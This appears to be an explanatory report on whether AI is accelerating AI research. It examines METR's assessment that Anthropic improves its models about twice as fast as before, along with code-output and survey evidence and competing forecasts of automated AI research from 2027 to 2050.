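The formula for R_AI doesn't include the speed of progress. A laboratory that doubles its budget may make discoveries twice as fast, but it also uses up the easy ones twice as fast, so the balance between the two rates stays the same. Progress can therefore be very fast while R_AI is below 1. It can also be slow at first when R_AI is above 1, because amplification just past the threshold looks much like ordinary growth.

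The length of the development cycle limits how fast gains can compound. If R_AI is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to reach the next system, an extra gain can grow by a factor of at most about 1.5 every six months, or 2.25 a year. More money can't raise that limit unless it shortens the cycle.

Amplification can also be temporary. Burtsev models a research approach with a limit, X, where progress gets harder without bound as capability approaches X, so R_AI must eventually fall below 1. In one illustrative scenario, R_AI is above 1 only between about 11 and 30 percent of the way to the limit. This brief period still leaves a lasting lead, and moving from 50 to 80 percent of the way takes about 12 years, compared with 72 years without feedback. In a weaker scenario, R_AI never reaches 1, but feedback still shortens the same stretch to 53 years. Burtsev chose these values to show how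 the model behaves, not to forecast dates, since nobody has measured a, χ or σ directly.

A new architecture or training method could raise the limit and increase R_AI again, so the end of one burst of amplification is weak evidence that progress has reached a final ceiling.

Measuring one laboratory may miss the feedback between laboratories. Suppose that each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to an average of 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other, through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Each laboratory alone has a reproduction number of 0.7, which is below the threshold of 1, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

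## Is AI research already speeding itself up?

For most of 2026, nearly everything outsiders knew about whether AI was speeding up research inside an AI laboratory came from the laboratory itself. The main exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that help from AI is probably the main reason. This is the best available evidence that AI research has begun to speed itself up, but readers can't check most of the information behind it.

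### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their combined effort equaled that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a news site. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

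The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes at length METR's description of the material Anthropic supplied. This included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training computation and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, counts of code, and spending on running AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. As *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out, METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's test results.

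METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. The full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was allowed to say where a finding depended on removed material, and it warned that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

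Bot Mutiny also lists weaknesses that METR disclosed in the process. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. These weaknesses matter more than usual because so much depends on trusting the people who saw the evidence, but they don't show that the findings are wrong.

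### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores for Anthropic's models have grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's comparison of the past year with the period from October 2023 to October 2025.

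Unreleased models affect this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. They finished training between July and October 2026. METR could place such models on the same timeline as released ones by using the date most Anthropic employees got access. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical and safety report that accompanies the model, had given an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single step up at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace.

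The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

Estimates of whether AI progress is speeding up depend on assumptions about task difficulty. Suppose a laboratory's best model solves 40 percent of a set of tasks one year, 50 percent the next and 65 percent the year after. If the tasks are evenly spaced in difficulty, progress was one and a half times as fast in the second interval. But if the tasks between the 50th and 65th percentiles are close in difficulty, a small advance could solve them all, and the pace may not have changed. An index that combines many benchmarks has to assume some spacing,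 and the true spacing is unknown.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. In that case, part of the acceleration would not be real. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

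METR's overall judgement therefore allowed a wider range than its confidence interval. For clearly defined tasks, most of the project's staff put Anthropic's current rate of improvement at roughly double its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, but a true figure of 1.3 times or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, they had initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because of diminishing returns and the dependence of progress on growing computation. The evidence moved them away from what they expected, which counts slightly in favour of the finding.

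The translation also gives METR's reasons for thinking the estimate could be wrong in either direction. It may be too low because some growth rates have recently risen further, and because the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than real-world effects. It may be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where training works best, and because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A return to normal after a slow period can look like acceleration, which is a problem for any claim of this kind.

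### Computing power, people or AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Training runs grew in both periods and no doubt contributed to progress in both, but to explain a change of pace, they would have had to grow faster than before. A laboratory that triples its training computation every year gets roughly the same boost each year, and would need something like ninefold growth to double it. METR ruled out faster growth as the cause using Anthropic's figures for training computation in each area, which the public can't see. The conclusion covers only training, and Anthropic may have increased the computing power for experiments and AI agents at a different rate.

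People may account for more of the speed-up than AI does. METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify behind Claude Mythos Preview to human research done without significant help from the AI models of the time. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Brinsa calls this a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty, and adds that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it.

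The guess implies a smaller effect than "twice as fast, mostly because of AI" may suggest. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI is responsible for 0.8 of the extra 1. Without that additional help, the pace would be 1.2, so AI has multiplied progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Models already helped somewhat during the earlier period, so their total effect is larger. Anthropic's public statements have often been about a doubling caused by AI, which is different from a doubling of the overall pace.

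AI mostly assists human researchers. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that colleagues used to leave some ideas untested when the coding would have taken a day or two, but now test many more with AI. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though staff described "signs of life". Anthropic's use of AI is a measured case of recursive self-improvement under the loose definition, but it doesn't meet the strict one.

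METR also saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, METR wrote that the lack of observed bottlenecks creates "a significant risk" of even faster acceleration. It also wrote that it wasn't confident in its assessment, and that its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

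Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so this finding is the hardest in the report for outsiders to judge. It is also limited evidence about whether researchers can replace computing power, because a fixed number of chips might be enough for twice the pace but far too few for ten times the pace.

### What Anthropic had said about itself

Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up from AI rose during the year, but most stayed below a doubling. In April, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview described the effect as "well short of" a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic's August risk report, quoted by Brinsa, reported a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz.

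METR read a private version of the August report, which was less definite than the public one. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but said the true overall factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

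The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates, and it matters only because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for the speed of its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

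METR (2026) had made similar complaints in May, when it reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large acceleration well before AI could do the whole job, which is close to what METR reported six months later.

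Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, answered the November report on the day it came out. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other laboratories how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks.

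Brinsa complains that the public "got the verdict without the evidence". McCandlish's second reason has some merit, because a list of the methods that sped up one laboratory would be useful to every other. But it is a stronger reason to remove the methods than to remove every intermediate measurement, and Anthropic alone decided what counted as a method and what counted as a measurement.

Another reason for caution is that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, in what KSL says could be the largest offering ever, and so stood to benefit from looking fast. Yet its public report in August had made it look slower than its private one did, which helped it stay below its own warning threshold. Because Anthropic has incentives to look both faster and slower than it is, one can't correct its figures simply by adjusting them downward.

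### Turning lines of code into research

Before METR's assessment, outsiders had only weaker indicators. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged (added to its shared software) in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. That share doesn't show how much more research the company got done. If engineers write as much by hand as they used to and Claude adds four times that amount, code output has risen fivefold. But output hasn't risen if Claude writes what engineers would have written, although they have more time for other work.

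The volume of code is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the figure would imply about researchers' total output. He started with a standard economic formula in which research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does:

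research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If the amount of code rises by a factor of M and other work doesn't change, output rises by a factor of M^β. With half of all time spent on coding and M = 8, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

This formula assumes a particular relationship between the two kinds of work. Kwa found that changing this assumption hardly affects the uplift, though one would expect it to be smaller if more code is nearly useless without more thinking, and larger if code can stand in for thinking. The table gives his results for different elasticities of substitution, a measure that is also central to the debate about chips and researchers.

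| Elasticity between coding and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

In the first row, extra code is worth little by itself, so researchers move most of their time to other work. To produce eight times as much code, they then need AI to make each hour of coding 23 times as productive, which frees a lot of time for thinking. In the last row, they spend nearly all their time on coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough. The two effects almost cancel out when code output has risen about 7.4 times (e²), and Anthropic's figure happens to be close to that. The choice of elasticity would matter more if output had risen twofold or fiftyfold.

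The calculation's weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it was before. In an experiment by METR in early 2025, developers allowed to use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per completed task. If AI has made Anthropic's code 1.83 times as long for the same work, near the middle of that range, real output has risen only 4.4 times. With that figure, a version of Kwa's model in which AI helps less with important code than with other code gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

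Padding probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of this period, so a change in style can't easily explain the further tripling. But staff may also be producing more code of little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, which nobody would have written by hand.

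Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and noted that some of his colleagues disagree. That figure is about researchers and not about the pace of progress, which also depends on computing power. He cites a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt that a laboratory's research speeds up roughly in proportion to

(acceleration of labour)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

With computing power held fixed, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa's central figure of 2.5 gives about 1.65. The METR assessment implied that AI had multiplied the pace by about 1.7, so the two approaches agree surprisingly well. They use different data, but both depend crucially on someone's judgement, the first about the exponents and the second about how much of the acceleration to credit to AI.

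*My picture of the present in AI* applies the same reasoning to a lower starting figure. It estimates that engineering is 1.6 times faster but overall progress is only 1.15 or 1.2 times faster. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the relevant labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress. A large speed-up reported by one team can therefore be consistent with a modest effect on overall progress.

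### Surveys, automation shares and research interns

Staff surveys give the largest estimates. In Anthropic's March 2026 survey, the median answer was that AI multiplied a person's output by four. In informal polls on the company's messaging system in October, staff using the most capable internal model estimated a multiple of about 12 on average. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

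*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, explains what the fourfold figure would literally mean. Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings, writing and thinking. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely. A twelvefold gain is even harder to believe. By Greenblatt's formula, it would speed up research about 3.9 times, well above anything METR found.

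METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, by clicking a reaction to a message, and they judged their own tasks, not the company's progress. They may also have misjudged those tasks. In METR's 2025 experiment, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Some of that was due to inexperience, which Anthropic's staff don't share. The doubling between the two polls may still be informative, even if the level in each poll isn't, provided people exaggerated by the same factor both times.

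Anthropic introduced a different measure, the R&D Automation Index, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision. The estimated share rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings.

The share of work that AI leads doesn't directly measure how much faster research becomes. If tasks had to be done one after another, and AI made 26 percent of the work instantaneous without changing the rest, the whole process would be 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if that 26 percent wasn't a bottleneck. It could also be much larger, because an AI that leads a quarter of the work probably assists with much of the rest. The index is a better measure of how fast responsibility is moving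 from people to machines, and six months of very rapid change is hard to dismiss as rating error.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached the milestone of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. Because the milestone is defined by what a system can do, OpenAI could reach it without its models improving any faster.

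All these indicators favour work that somebody has already defined. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on less defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 received research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

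Two papers are a tiny sample, and Anthropic has since trained several stronger models. Still, the result fits METR's interviews, which suggest that AI runs experiments quickly while people decide which ones are worth doing. Faster experiments help only as long as those people have enough good ideas to test and enough attention to interpret the results.

### Steadier trends in public

The best publicly available models do not yet show the acceleration one might expect if the leading laboratories were all speeding up. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by an average of 14 points a year since September 2024, according to its September 2026 data insight on the trend. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the average but nowhere near double it.

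Both findings could be right. The public index can't include models that only Anthropic's staff have used, which account for part of METR's estimate. The index also follows whichever company is ahead, so a company that had been progressing slowly could double its pace without changing the pace at the frontier, and METR suspected that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. If the internal models are as good as their scores indicate, the public trend should steepen once comparable models come out. If it doesn't, the case that Anthropic's pace doubled will be weaker.

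Public data show an earlier acceleration, which illustrates how hard it is to attribute such changes. Epoch AI compared several ways of describing progress on four measures. On three of the measures, the best fit gave a separate straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

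Several changes happened within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation for each answer. People had introduced these methods, so the earlier speed-up could have happened without AI speeding up its own development. Timing alone also can't show that AI caused the later speed-up at Anthropic.

A combined growth rate can also rise when none of its components is growing faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd gives the example of AI company revenue. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualised 8 in early 2026. Throughout that period, OpenAI's revenue grew threefold to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. The combined rate rose because Anthropic became a larger share of the total.

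Counting discoveries would avoid some of the problems with benchmark scores, because a new proof or a newly found software flaw is useful whether or not it raises a score. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush took this approach for METR in August 2026, using public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. But the number of discoveries also depends on how many people use AI to look for them. And a laboratory is unlikely to publish the algorithmic discoveries that give it an advantage, which matter most for feedback.

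### A jump, a faster pace and a compounding one

Suppose a laboratory used to gain 10 points a year on some index, then gained 19 in the year after October 2025. It may have made a single advance worth 9 points and otherwise continued as before. It may have moved to a steady pace of 19 points a year. Or its pace may have risen continuously from the old level to a little over three times that level by the end of the year.

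| Months since October 2025 | Old pace | One jump, then the old pace | Steady faster pace | Compounding pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 11.5 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 5 | 14 | 9.5 | 6.8 |
| 12 | 10 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| 18 | 15 | 24 | 28.5 | 41 |

The last three columns all show 1.9 times the earlier progress after a year, but the laboratory's pace at the 12-month mark differs. It is the old pace in the first case, 1.9 times that pace in the second and about 3.2 times in the third. The pace continues to accelerate only in the third case, where it compounds.

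The evidence looked most like a jump in spring 2026. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of its models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which rose by about 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, or about five months of progress at that rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only about 1 point above it. Opus 4.7 wasn't Anthropic's best model, so its score was weak evidence of how fast the best models were improving, but one exceptional model wasn't much evidence of a new trend either.

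According to Brinsa, the unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible to METR than a one-time jump. But a total for the year isn't enough to tell whether the faster pace is steady or compounding. METR compares one rate before October 2025 with one rate after it, which summarises the year as a single pace, and a handful of models with uncertain scores can't reliably show whether the pace kept rising during the year.

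METR believes that AI's contribution grew over the year and that other factors mattered more at the beginning. If the total pace of progress held steady, AI was replacing a fading boost, such as the benefit of a few human discoveries in 2025. A compounding process would require the total pace to rise as AI added to it. Some growth rates did rise further in the most recent data, which is one reason METR thinks its estimate might be too low. But continued hiring and larger computing budgets could produce the same rise without a feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself.

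By April 2027, 18 months after the change, the three possibilities in the table differ by many points. The models Anthropic trains that winter should be enough to tell a compounding pace from a jump, as long as the benchmarks behind the AECI are still hard enough to show the difference.

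## What follows for forecasts of self-accelerating AI?

Within a week of METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, some forecasters were predicting fully automated AI research, or even superintelligence, in 2027. Superintelligence here means AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. Other forecasters put comparable milestones decades away. Few people on either side expect AI to stop improving soon. They disagree about whether progress will speed up, hold steady or slow down, and about how much improvement each milestone requires.

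### From a doubling to superintelligence within a year

Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Her piece appeared one day after METR published its assessment. Cotra works at METR, but she had no part in the assessment and didn't see the material that Anthropic removed.

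She begins by working out how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers.

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training computation. If AI doubles the overall pace through algorithms alone, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widens the range to between 2 and 3.
2. Better algorithms require experiments as well as researchers. If computing power for experiments and labour matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. A pace 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
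3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary uplift at about 10.

If algorithms normally account for a share s of progress, doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithms to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast. That is 3 times as fast when s is a half and 2.5 times when it is two-thirds.

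The second step depends heavily on the equal weights. If labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the same range would require an uplift of only 2.7 to 4.8. Cotra also credits AI with the whole doubling. If AI multiplied the pace by only about 1.7, as METR's estimates imply, the uplift in her second step would fall to between 4 and 6.

Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is close to the twelvefold uplift in Anthropic's informal staff polls, though METR gave those very little weight. She explains that a tenfold uplift would be like giving every researcher ten days to think and read, as well as code, for each day that passes outside. Redwood Research found even a fourfold uplift very unlikely in that literal sense. Anyone who agrees should doubt one of the earlier steps in Cotra's estimate. Perhaps progress has not doubled, AI accounts for less of the increase, or labour matters more than she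 assumed.

Getting from a tenfold uplift to superintelligence requires also assuming that the acceleration compounds. A simplified calculation, not Cotra's own model, shows how this can lead to such an early date. Suppose the pace of progress doubled over the past year, and each further doubling of the pace takes the same amount of progress as the last. Since that progress now comes twice as fast, the next doubling takes 6 months, the one after that 3 months, and so on, so all the remaining doublings fit into 12 months. The table shows what happens if each doubling takes more progress than the one before.

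| Progress needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Next doubling | Second | Third | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | Infinite pace within 12 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months | Infinite pace within 36 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | The pace doubles every year |
| 2.5 times as much | 15 months | 18.8 months | 23.4 months | The pace rises more and more slowly |

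No real process reaches an infinite pace, but the case in the first row could still produce many years' worth of progress before chips or training times limited it. Nobody has measured which row is right.

The date is also very sensitive to the starting figure. In the first row, if the pace rose from 1 to p over the past year, it becomes infinite after another 1/(p − 1) years. That is three years and four months if the pace rose to 1.3 times its old value, the low end of METR's range, and six months if it rose to 3 times, the high end. The calculation doesn't apply if the pace instead jumped once and has been steady since, which is also consistent with the available scores.

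Cotra calls her estimate of the uplift "very uncertain" and says that a substantially higher or lower figure is plausible. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), she also agreed that the debate most urgently needs more and better evidence. She makes a good case that compounding on this scale would be extremely fast, but gives much less reason to think it is under way.

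### The AI Futures Project's dates

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, in this scenario coding agents speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group expected AI to speed up research less in the early stages. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the next update changed little.

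Forecasts changed a great deal after METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. At this milestone, a company would prefer having AI and no human researchers to having the world's best human researchers and no AI. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. The group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

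Lifland and colleagues used several methods, each of which extends a different trend.

| Method | What it extends or assumes | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of progress, applied to judging which research is worth doing | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff estimates of how much AI multiplies their output | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
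| Uplift per ECI point | The growing effect of each extra point on software research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Feedback from software alone is strong enough for runaway growth | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first method is the most important for the argument about feedback because it extends the recent pace in a straight line, without needing any further acceleration. So showing that the feedback is too weak to sustain itself would not refute a date in 2027. A critic would have to show that the recent pace won't last, or that better benchmark scores don't bring better research judgement. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed on open-ended research questions, which is some evidence for the second objection.

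The last method simulates many futures and keeps only those that match the speed-up of 1.7 that METR's report implies. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive in the group, fewer than 4 percent of the futures had progress speeding up that much by November 2026. Discarding the rest makes sense if that figure is right. But suppose, for illustration, that a report like METR's would appear 80 percent of the time if the speed-up were real and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. Starting from 4 percent, the probability that the speed-up is real would rise only to 25 percent, though anyone who expected a large speed-up beforehand would end up much higher. A surprising measurement therefore shouldn't completely override the model's forecast. Adding a requirement that the futures match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May also gives later dates than February.

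The agreement between the methods is less reassuring than it looks because most of them rely on Anthropic's scores, surveys or task ratings, so an error peculiar to Anthropic would shift several dates at once. Lifland and colleagues warned that they wrote the update quickly and it might contain modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to undermine its main conclusions. They also couldn't firmly establish why their earlier model had been wrong.

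In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz accepts that dates should move earlier but thinks some people have overreacted. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. His forecast seems a better summary of the evidence than a firm prediction for 2027, since the earliest dates depend on one company's recent data.

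### Longer tasks by 2028

More than 20 researchers, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a joint paper in September 2026, before METR's assessment. Exame reported on it in *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*. According to the paper, some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

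The trend in METR's time horizons gives a similar date without any extra acceleration. If a model in March 2026 had a 50 percent chance of completing a 16-hour task, and the horizon doubled every four months, six doublings would bring it to 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work, by March 2028. At the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months, it would take until September 2029.

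This arithmetic assumes that the trend continues far beyond the tasks METR can measure reliably. A 50 percent success rate is also a low standard for a six-month project, and most research projects are less clearly defined than METR's tasks. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) considers 80 percent reliability on month-long tasks unlikely by the start of 2028. It says that automating all AI research by then would probably take a breakthrough that broke the existing trend. Only if the doubling at Anthropic lasts could it be such a break.

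### Reasons to expect slower progress

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, was 2047. An expert who held both median expert views would give AGI about a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050.

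The panel's definition counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could therefore take over AI research years before it counted as AGI, because it might still be worse than a good lawyer or diplomat. The panel also answered before METR's report, and the institute itself says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The survey is good evidence that in spring 2026 many well-informed people expected a long wait for AGI, but it is little evidence of how they would interpret the events of the autumn.

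The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One possible reason, as *METR Time Horizons* argues, is that reinforcement learning can't keep outgrowing the rest of the computing budget. If it starts at 1 percent of a budget that triples each year, and spending on it grows tenfold each year, its share rises to about 3 percent after one year, 11 percent after two and 37 percent after three. Another tenfold increase would take more than the whole budget, so from then on spending on reinforcement learning can grow little faster than the budget does.

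AGI could arrive soon even if progress slows. The same post still gave a median of about three years until AGI. A slowdown also wouldn't show that feedback from AI research is weak, since progress might have slowed even more without it.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that influential forecasts have relied too much on benchmarks. In OpenAI's data on its own research work, the length of task its models could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work.

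This evidence counts more against the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 than against Cotra's forecast of a large uplift, since AI can speed up people it can't yet replace. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to establish a long-term trend, but they come from the kind of work the forecasts are about.

Mother Jones reports that later in November, OpenAI published richer data than METR had been able to release. On a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found that its models' rate of improvement had increased only slightly. Its staff still found AI very useful, and many of them used tens of thousands of dollars' worth a day.

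If AI help had doubled the pace of research everywhere, OpenAI should have seen a larger effect. Anthropic may use AI more effectively, or its recent scores may partly reflect catching up after a slow period. OpenAI's result makes the catching-up explanation more likely than it would seem from METR's report alone. But OpenAI also measured itself, and an independent assessment there would be more informative.

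### Feedback, bottlenecks and definitions

Different definitions explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. Lifland and colleagues are mainly forecasting the automation of one occupation, while the Forecasting Research Institute asked about nearly all occupations. But Lifland and colleagues would disagree sharply with the median expert even if they used the same definition. They give roughly even odds that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, and such AI is close to what the institute calls AGI.

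Whether a threshold has been crossed also depends on how it is defined. Anthropic's scaling policy sets one at the point where AI has plausibly made progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks METR's report shows that it already has. Both describe roughly the same pace, and neither claim implies superintelligence within a year.

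Cotra's extrapolation differs from one that assumes a steady pace in how strong the feedback is. That strength depends on r, the returns to research effort, and on how much of the research AI can do, and it determines which row of the first table applies. The OpenAI result is also relevant, because feedback should eventually appear at every laboratory that uses similar AI in similar ways.

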